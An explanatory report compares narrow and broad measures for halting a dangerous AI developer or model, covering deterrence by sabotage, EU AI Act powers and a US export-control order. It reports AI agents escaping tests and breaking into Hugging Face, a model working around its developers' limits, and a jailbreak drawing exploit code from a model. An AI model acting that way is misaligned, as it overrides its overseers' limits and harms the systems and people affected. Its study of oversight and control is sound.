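# Narrow and broad interventions to restrain a dangerous AI developer or model

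## What makes an intervention narrow or broad

Governments and AI companies have begun to plan for an AI developer or model becoming dangerous enough to stop. The planners disagree most about how much to stop. A narrow intervention targets one developer, model, capability, site or person and is meant to leave everyone else alone. A broad intervention affects many actors, or infrastructure that many people share, to reach the dangerous developer or model.

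Suppose a company is training a new model in a single data centre. Late in training, the company's tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks and that it sometimes works around the limits its developers set. The company wants to carry on. The government could order the company to stop and, if it refuses, switch off the data centre, but several rivals may be only months behind and would still be free to build the same thing. Forbidding every developer to train a model of that size would cover the rivals too, but it would also halt a great deal of work that has harmed nobody.

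### Weights, compute, and the difference between training and running

How much the government gains by switching off the building depends on what is in it. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and training is the long process of adjusting the weights until the network performs well. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

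Compute means the chips and the processing they do. Training a model takes far more compute than running the finished model (inference). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. He puts the weights of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive.

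The date therefore matters a good deal in the example. During training, the project needs a very large building with a large supply of electricity and cooling, and cutting the power stops the work. Once training ends, the dangerous thing is a terabyte of numbers that may already exist in several places, because developers train with many working copies at once and save versions along the way.

This contrast between training and running a model reflects current technology and could fade. "Reasoning" models do better when they process a problem for longer, so running them can also take a lot of compute. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only when run with a very large amount of compute, large sites might still be the only ones that need monitoring. Engineers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites, which would mean that training no longer needs a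 single building.

### A developer and a model are different targets

A developer is an organisation, so a government can put pressure on its staff, money, premises or directors, who answer to a court. A model is a file, and it survives the company's closure wherever someone has kept a copy. Even if the company deletes the file, its staff still know how to train another.

How well an order against a model works depends on who holds the model's weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can cut off every user at once. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, no one can do that. Hosting sites can take the files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

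An intervention can also target a capability. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that in November 2026 the California governor's office recommended, among other things, a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Such a cap would leave the company and the model in place and take away one use. But a capability can spread even if the original model file never moves, because developers can train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

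An order can have effects far beyond its stated target. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) described widespread confusion about the government's legal authority to suspend AI technology.

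### Five meanings of "narrow"

People call a measure narrow for at least five reasons: it affects few actors, it removes few capabilities, it covers a small area, it ends soon, or whoever ordered it can undo it. A measure is often narrow in some of these senses and broad in others. For example, a strike on one data centre affects a single site but is very hard to reverse. A ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country affects every buyer there, but the government that imposed it can easily lift it.

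The area an intervention covers is an especially poor guide to its breadth when a few sites supply the world. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. The Substack essay *systematically dismantle the ai compute*, which calls for getting rid of AI chips and the factories that build them, places the main parts of the supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. Closing those factories would affect every AI developer in the world, even though the sites cover a small area.

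An intervention can also cover many actors but remove few capabilities, or the reverse. Barnett describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers get round the ban. This would bind every developer in every participating country, but people could keep running existing models as long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous. The June order applied to only one company but took away everything its two models could do.

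Some proposals would require broad preparation but could be used narrowly. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, an idea that Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* revisits. Every cutting-edge chip would have to carry the mechanism, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. An authority could then, in principle, withhold permission from a single operator. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues for a global "Off Switch", meaning technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that could shut down one sufficiently dangerous project or keep a worldwide moratorium in place for decades. It is reasonable to worry that a government with such infrastructure would not limit itself to the narrow use, and engineering alone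 cannot resolve that worry.

How long an intervention lasts depends more on the rule for ending it than on the type of measure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes circuit breakers from escalatory measures. Circuit breakers automatically interrupt a runaway process and reset quickly, as when stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Escalatory measures respond to an AI system that is working against its human opponents, and officials keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. The same network cut could last an hour under the first rule and have no fixed end under the second. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* similarly notes that many American state emergency statutes give governors sweeping powers, and that several states set firm limits only after the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, Pennsylvania's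 voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Reversibility needs the most care, because undoing a measure does not undo the harm it caused. An operator can restore electricity in a minute, but a patient whose ventilator stopped may already have died. The effects of inaction can also be hard to reverse. Barnett rates developments that could cause governments to lose their power to restrain AI. He judges several almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model and publicly releasing one. He rates the wide spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. These are one author's judgements, and he argues for early restraint. Still, they explain why someone might prefer a broad measure that is easy to lift over a narrow one that comes too late.

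### Ten measures compared

The table lists the measures roughly from narrowest to broadest. The reversibility column refers to undoing the measure itself, not the damage it does while in force. All entries are approximate.

| Measure | Target | Who can order it | Reversibility | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | A model on its developer's servers | The developer, or a government with legal power over it | Easy | The model's customers |
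| Cap one capability, such as automated AI research | One use of AI inside a company | The developer; a government, if proposed laws pass | Easy | Researchers with harmless projects |
| Withhold chip authorisations (proposed) | The chips of one operator | Whoever issues the authorisations | Easy | Others who rely on the same chips |
| Switch off one data centre | One site | The owner or the national government | Easy while the equipment is intact | Other tenants of the site |
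| Destroy one data centre | One site | A state, by force | Hard; someone must rebuild | Staff, neighbours, other tenants |
| Restrict chip exports | Buyers in whole countries | The exporting state | Easy to lift; hard to reimpose on chips already sold | Ordinary buyers, chip makers |
| Ban training above a compute threshold | Every frontier developer | One state at home; many states by agreement | Easy in law, though lost time stays lost | Developers and future users of harmless models |
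| Shut down cloud regions or parts of a national network | Shared computing and communications | National governments with the operators | Fairly easy, but a surviving AI system may restart | Businesses and public services |
| Close chip factories and scrap AI chips | The world's supply of AI compute | The few states that host the factories | Very hard | Everyone who depends on advanced chips |
| Shut down the global internet | All connected computers | No single authority | Uncertain; connections may return before supply chains do | Nearly everyone |

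Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes that cut across these rows. Class 0 stays within a single facility. Class 1 covers groups of data centres, cloud regions, networks and autonomous robots. Class 2 goes further than any row above. It shuts down power and production, and would probably affect medical care, food and water for billions of people. He thinks officials are unlikely ever to need to close just two or three data centres, because an incident too large for one will probably involve many cooperating or copied systems. If he is right, the scale is less smooth than it appears, because officials would go from closing one data centre to closing many.

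Much of the legal authority behind the column on who can order a measure does not yet exist. Under the California recommendations, officials could halt a model at once on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and rescind the order when the danger passed. California has no such power now, and the recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. At the federal level, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. For a coordinated international halt, even the technical groundwork is at an early stage. *Technical Requirements for Halting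 Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would have to build first.

### Loss of control

The most drastic interventions in the table make sense only in an extreme situation, which most of the literature calls loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system is running outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A rogue AI is an AI system responsible for a loss of control.

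This definition is strict. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident probably doesn't meet the definition, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the idea more loosely, as AI systems operating outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", and explicitly includes cases where people passively hand control over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its discussion to systems that actively undermine control.

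Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities in AI systems, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. However, its evidence predates December 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in came more than half a year later.

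Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on the two halves of the definition. Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but only earlier preparation can help where it would be impossible. The location of the system matters as much. A narrow measure can still reach all of a localised system, because the system runs and keeps its weights only at known sites. Once copies run elsewhere, an order to the original developer may accomplish very little.

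### Four views and five questions

People who accept that a developer or a model may one day need stopping hold roughly four views about how to do it. Some would stop only the dangerous project, by threat or by force. The best-known version of this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Others would use law and commercial pressure against one developer or one model. Barnett and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argue that governments should be able to restrict frontier development everywhere. A fourth group would focus on making societies harder to damage, and is wary of force at any scale.

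The choice among these views turns on five questions:

1. If a government removes one project, does another soon take its place?
2. Does a limited attack stay limited, or does the other side answer with something larger?
3. Can anyone capture an AI system that exists in many copies?
4. What would worldwide measures, such as an internet shutdown, achieve against a rogue AI?
5. How much harm to bystanders can the danger justify?

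## The case for stopping only the dangerous project

The fullest argument for narrow action by states is *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said the paper was partly a response to a proposal, made the year before, for the United States to build superintelligence in a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks and his co-authors think no rival would let such a programme finish.

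Their alternative would let most developers carry on building and selling AI. States would threaten to sabotage a project only if it seemed likely to give one country dominance or to escape control. Hendrycks does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily, and he would rather see countries compete over robots, chips and drones than over who gets superintelligence first.

### A threat whether or not the rival keeps control

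The argument starts with a state whose rival is approaching superintelligence and might manage to control it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later restatement of the case, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. The worst case is the loss of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each power being able to retaliate after a first strike. A missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike would remove that ability, and so would an AI system that could locate submerged submarines. The rival's promises of peaceful use would offer little reassurance, since it could break them at any time.

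If the rival loses control, every other state faces a powerful AI system that nobody directs, and even the rival's allies have good reason to object. An outside government cannot tell in advance whether the rival will keep control, but it doesn't need to, because both outcomes threaten its survival.

This reasoning assumes that superintelligence is possible fairly soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage. Hendrycks argues that anyone who rejects the second assumption is betting that few destabilising technological breakthroughs remain, and that governments won't take that bet. This seems right about how defence ministries plan, but only once they take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. But in the interview, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not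 think Chinese officials were paying attention to the idea yet.

### Why AI projects are hard to defend

A state that feels threatened also needs a way to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects offer several. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most companies have weak security by the standards of a major intelligence service. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

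Developers could protect themselves better, but that would take time and money they want to spend on the race. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that burying a data centre, the most obvious physical defence, would add years to construction and make cooling much harder, and that a rival could sabotage the site while it was being built. Keeping secrets would also be difficult. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build. He thinks companies would lose much of their workforce if they required security clearances for all staff.

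The imbalance between attack and defence is plausible while a project depends on one or a few giant sites and the model's weights are stored only there. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest during training.

### From exposure to deterrence

States with both a motive and the means will prepare to sabotage rival projects, and each will expect the others to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing takes little political will at first, since intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan attacks on it. A government considering a bid for dominance must then assume that it will lose its investment before the project succeeds. If it believes this, it has much less reason to try. The deterrence is mutual because each side's projects are equally vulnerable.

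The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts the project before anyone can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM doesn't require a state to know who attacked it. A government may decide against starting a project simply because someone would probably wreck it.

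Critics have called the threat of sabotage aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotaging its project can be proportionate self-defence. They admit that most governments do not yet see building superintelligence as a hostile act, but expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They expect states to make these threats anyway, and most of their advice is about keeping the threats from escalating. Their supporters have been less careful to distinguish prediction from advocacy. Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. In practice the distinction is small, because the paper itself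 recommends that states get better at disabling AI projects.

The simplest version of this approach needs no treaty, which is a large practical advantage. One government can decide to watch a rival's projects and prepare to disrupt them, while a worldwide halt needs many governments to agree and then check on one another. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could also make such agreements possible. Wary states are unlikely to accept a promise to halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and preparations for sabotage would provide some of that ability.

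### The red line

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning the point at which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. A large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers would count, but developers' current use of AI to help with research would not.

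Hendrycks described to Frazier and colleagues why this step might matter so much. He put OpenAI's research staff at around 200 people. He said a company with an AI system as good as a top researcher could run 100,000 copies of it, each working around the clock at perhaps 100 times human speed. Progress might then accelerate enough to turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. People would also have little chance to check each new system before it built the next, which raises the risk of losing control. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has run AI researchers at this scale. Extra researchers also help less if experiments still have to wait for chips.

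The red line leaves out some dangerous capabilities. An AI system with expert knowledge of viruses could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but Hendrycks doesn't think this would lead superpowers to sabotage each other. Terrorists with such weapons would threaten every superpower, so the superpowers share an interest in keeping the capability away from terrorists. He thinks sabotage becomes likely when a capability upsets the balance between the major powers.

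The authors have three reasons for thinking that a rival could see a recursion coming and disrupt it in time:

- The project would be very large. Hendrycks notes that satellites would pick up a giant data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.
- Rivals could learn a good deal about the work inside. He called the United States "basically an open book" on AI.
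- The recursion would last long enough for a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a post in which Hendrycks said a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable". Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

The evidence for the first reason is better than for the others. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but one serving customers would look much the same from above as one running thousands of AI researchers. A state needs spies or inspectors to tell the difference. The estimate of months to years is a forecast about something that has never happened. MIRI, for example, thinks a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify and stop.

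If the recursion turns out to be too late a trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. They also argue that the line needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But a threat can be too vague, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening sabotage at the arrival of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term people define in many ways) would give a rival almost no information.

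The red line may be close. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, predicts much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Partial automation would not cross the line that Hendrycks and Khoja draw, but if Christiano is right, governments have little time to agree on what would cross it or to set up inspections.

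### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from acts that states commit routinely to acts close to war. MIRI argues for starting with the milder ones because this gives the rival a chance to back down and lets a state that is unsure how well they work find out before trying harsher ones.

Espionage is the mildest intervention. A state tries to learn what its rival is building, how far along the project is and who is in charge. This doesn't stop the project by itself, but every stronger intervention depends on it, because a state that misjudges a project may attack something harmless or act too late.

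The next rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work so that the finished model turns out worse than expected. The precedent cited is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developer might never be certain that anyone had interfered, which makes retaliation less likely. But the developer also may not realise it is being warned, and if it blames its own engineers, it may try again.

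An overt cyberattack, which the attacker doesn't try to hide, interrupts the project by disabling systems that its data centre needs, such as the power supply. The victim knows the interruption was deliberate, so the attack serves as a warning as well as causing a delay. It may also affect anyone else who uses the disabled systems.

A kinetic strike physically destroys the data centre or something it depends on. The damage would probably take much longer to repair than damage from a cyberattack, and the strike could kill people. Hendrycks and colleagues include this rung because some leaders might consider a strike less dangerous than letting a rival dominate the world or lose control of a superintelligence. They think strikes would probably be unnecessary, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that strikes would be extremely escalatory.

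The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, or makes the conventional and nuclear threats that great powers already make. An intervention at this level is no longer narrow. It is proposed only as a last resort for dire circumstances, but it still affects the lower rungs, because a rival deciding how to answer a cyberattack will consider where the exchange could end.

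### Keeping the action narrow

Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be dangerous if states threaten AI projects without agreed rules. They therefore propose several measures that would help a state stop one project without hitting anything else or starting a larger conflict.

The first is to make the escalation ladder known to both sides. Nuclear rivals learned to signal which acts would lead to which responses, and the authors want AI powers to do the same for spying, sabotage and strikes. If a data centre suddenly lost power during a political crisis, a government that already knew its rival would disable a project of that kind could recognise the act as a limited response. Without that knowledge, it might think a general attack had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should keep talking as the technology changes, since a ladder drawn up today may not fit next year's projects.

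The second measure is to develop better ways of disabling a project by cyberattack, with the aim of avoiding bombing. A state whose only effective weapon is a missile must either use it or do nothing. A reliable cyberattack gives the state a less violent option that it can also stop more easily. However, the preparations may look like plans for a first strike, and a state with a cheap and deniable weapon may use it sooner.

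The third is to put large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks borrows this from nuclear planning, where "city avoidance" came to mean aiming missiles at the other side's military bases rather than its population. An attack on a remote site would endanger fewer people. If the site also had its own power plant, disabling that plant would not cut off a city's electricity. This proposal reduces harm to bystanders more directly than any of the others, and a government could adopt it without anyone else's agreement. But it would do nothing for data centres that companies have already built near towns.

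The fourth is transparency. Most data centres run ordinary services for businesses and consumers, and the authors want a state to be able to tell these centres apart from a dangerous project. They suggest that the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections of the other. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Developers would worry about inspectors stealing their secrets, so the authors suggest that AI systems could do part of the inspecting and report only whether the site is breaking the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early work on such methods as promising but incomplete.

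MIRI notes that the proposal needs inspections to justify a threat and the threat to obtain inspections, so it is unclear how to begin. Even with inspections, each side has to leave its projects somewhat vulnerable for the threat to remain credible. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, so companies would need enough security to stop those groups but not enough to shut out a superpower. It is not obvious that companies can achieve this.

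The last measure is controlling chip smuggling. Deterrence works on governments that weigh consequences and want to survive. It may not work on an extremist group or a reckless regime, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop such actors from acquiring many AI chips. Better records of where the chips are would also make it harder for anyone to build a large project in secret. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The fund was campaigning for a bill requiring location checks on AI chips, so its figure warrants some caution, but even a much smaller number would greatly limit what other states can see.

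The bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where chips are, which the fund says can be done without kill switches or hardware changes. It is therefore milder than chip authorisations, though it would still track every advanced chip to find a few dangerous projects. MAIM leaves most developers free to work, but they are still observed.

### Deterrence and denial

MAIM could succeed through deterrence or denial. In deterrence, the rival decides not to start its project, or stops it before anyone attacks, because of the threat. In denial, the threat has failed or nobody made one, so the attack itself has to work.

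The two are easy to mix up because strategists also speak of "deterrence by denial". MIRI explains that this means threatening to make an act fail, while "deterrence by punishment" means threatening to make the other side suffer even if the act succeeds. Arming an ally so that an invasion would fail is deterrence by denial, and threatening an invader with economic sanctions is deterrence by punishment. Most of the MAIM ladder is deterrence by denial. The top rung adds punishment, because it includes attacks on things unrelated to AI, which don't stop the AI project.

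The same evidence can affect the cases for deterrence and denial differently. Suppose researchers showed that a developer could rebuild within three months of losing its largest data centre. Denial would then delay the developer by only three months, unless the attacker kept striking. Deterrence would weaken too, but perhaps less, because a cautious government might still refuse to put enormous sums into a project that rivals would keep attacking, and it might not believe the three-month estimate. If governments instead tend to ignore threats of this kind, deterrence would fail, but an attack could still succeed against a government that never expected it.

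The evidence for deterrence so far consists mostly of analogies. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. That is encouraging, but fear of retaliation is only one possible reason. Hendrycks himself mentions another, that the American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other. A state also gains little from blacking out a rival's cities in peacetime, whereas superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, could decide who holds power in the world. If leaders agree, they will be harder to deter from pursuing it.

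The argument for denial relies on how exposed large AI projects are today. That exposure shows that a state could damage a project, but not that it could prevent the project from being finished. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined developer, and notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja now also make a weaker claim, that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused every inspection and fortified its sites, other governments would learn something about its intentions. The threat has to achieve much less in this version, but the version gives up the most attractive promise of the original, that nobody will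 need to carry out the threat.

That essay, from September 2025, seems to be the authors' latest account of MAIM. AI Frontiers' page *Dan Hendrycks* lists his articles up to September 2026 and shows nothing newer on deterrence. The authors have never presented MAIM as permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might eventually accept the creation of a superintelligence if several countries took part and clearly shared the benefits.

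## Legal and commercial action against one developer or one model

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for a project in a rival state, where outside courts have no power. Most leading AI developers are companies that sell to customers, buy chips, rent computing and must obey courts. A government can use any of those ties to stop a developer without attacking anything, and the developer can also stop itself. Governments and companies tried several of these measures in 2026, which makes them easier to judge than sabotage.

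| Measure | Who can order it | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or restrict a model | The European Commission in the EU; the US government through export controls | Access for the users or market concerned | The developer's other models, and often the same model elsewhere |
| Fine the developer | The European Commission, subject to a court | Nothing directly | Everything, unless the developer changes course |
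| Audit the developer or model | The European Commission, or the developer by invitation | Nothing directly | Everything, while the auditors work |
| Exclude the developer from government supply chains | A government department | Use of its products in that department's contracts | Sales to everyone else |
| Cut off chips or cloud service | The supplier, or a government with power over the supplier | New chip deliveries, or work on that supplier's machines | Chips already delivered, and weights stored elsewhere |
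| Suspend work voluntarily | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses | Its other work, and its rivals' |

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act includes several of these measures. It places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have extra time to comply for models released before the duties took effect. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk on a very large scale. Providers must test these models for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect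 the models against cyberattack.

The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the answers are not enough, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the model and to source code.

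According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk in the EU. A recall has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In principle, the Commission could request a recall before it had evaluated anything, though a company would probably fight a recall based on so little evidence. If the provider offers its own way to reduce the risk, the Commission may make that offer binding and close the case.

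A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

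These rules work well for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe and has time to argue its case, but less well in an emergency. The hearing takes time, and a developer that expected a model to earn it many billions might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market also doesn't stop its provider from selling it in the United States or using it internally. The incidents that most alarmed officials in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, happened while companies were testing or training models, before anyone had bought them, so market removal would not have prevented them. A demand to reduce the risk might have helped more, if the Commission had known what was happening inside the companies.

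### Use of the EU powers since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the other set, which concerned copyright more than danger, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies also received requests, which suggests that the Commission means to use its powers on foreign developers that sell in Europe.

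On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously linked a possible recall to specific incidents in public.

The Commission followed this with further questions rather than a recall. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their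 agents are doing. She added that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation, market restriction or fine against a general-purpose model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to go through the whole sequence, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to become able to check claims about compute use and test results.

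In November, the Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had caused harm. An authority needs to know this before it can choose which model to remove. The Commission may still do more, since three months is not long for a new regulator.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government acted much faster with its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June and received the order at 5:21pm on 12 June. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

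Export controls usually restrict what crosses a border, but they can also restrict what a foreigner may use inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This order barred every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone's access to both. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

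The government's letter gave no details of its concern, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained more fully that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after learning of the researchers' report.

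Anthropic thought this a poor reason to withdraw a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the order removed a popular product but left almost all of the capability described in the report available in other models. Officials may still have worried that a wider jailbreak would follow and expose the underlying model's much stronger abilities. Anthropic says nobody had found such a jailbreak, but also that it probably cannot make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

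On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reportedly refused earlier requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The order therefore won the government substantial concessions that requests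 had not, even if the original danger was small.

Many of Anthropic's customers had built its models into their own software. The National Law Review warned that these customers could lose service even if all their staff were American. Some programs switch automatically to a supplier's newest model, so a company might not have known that it depended on Fable 5.

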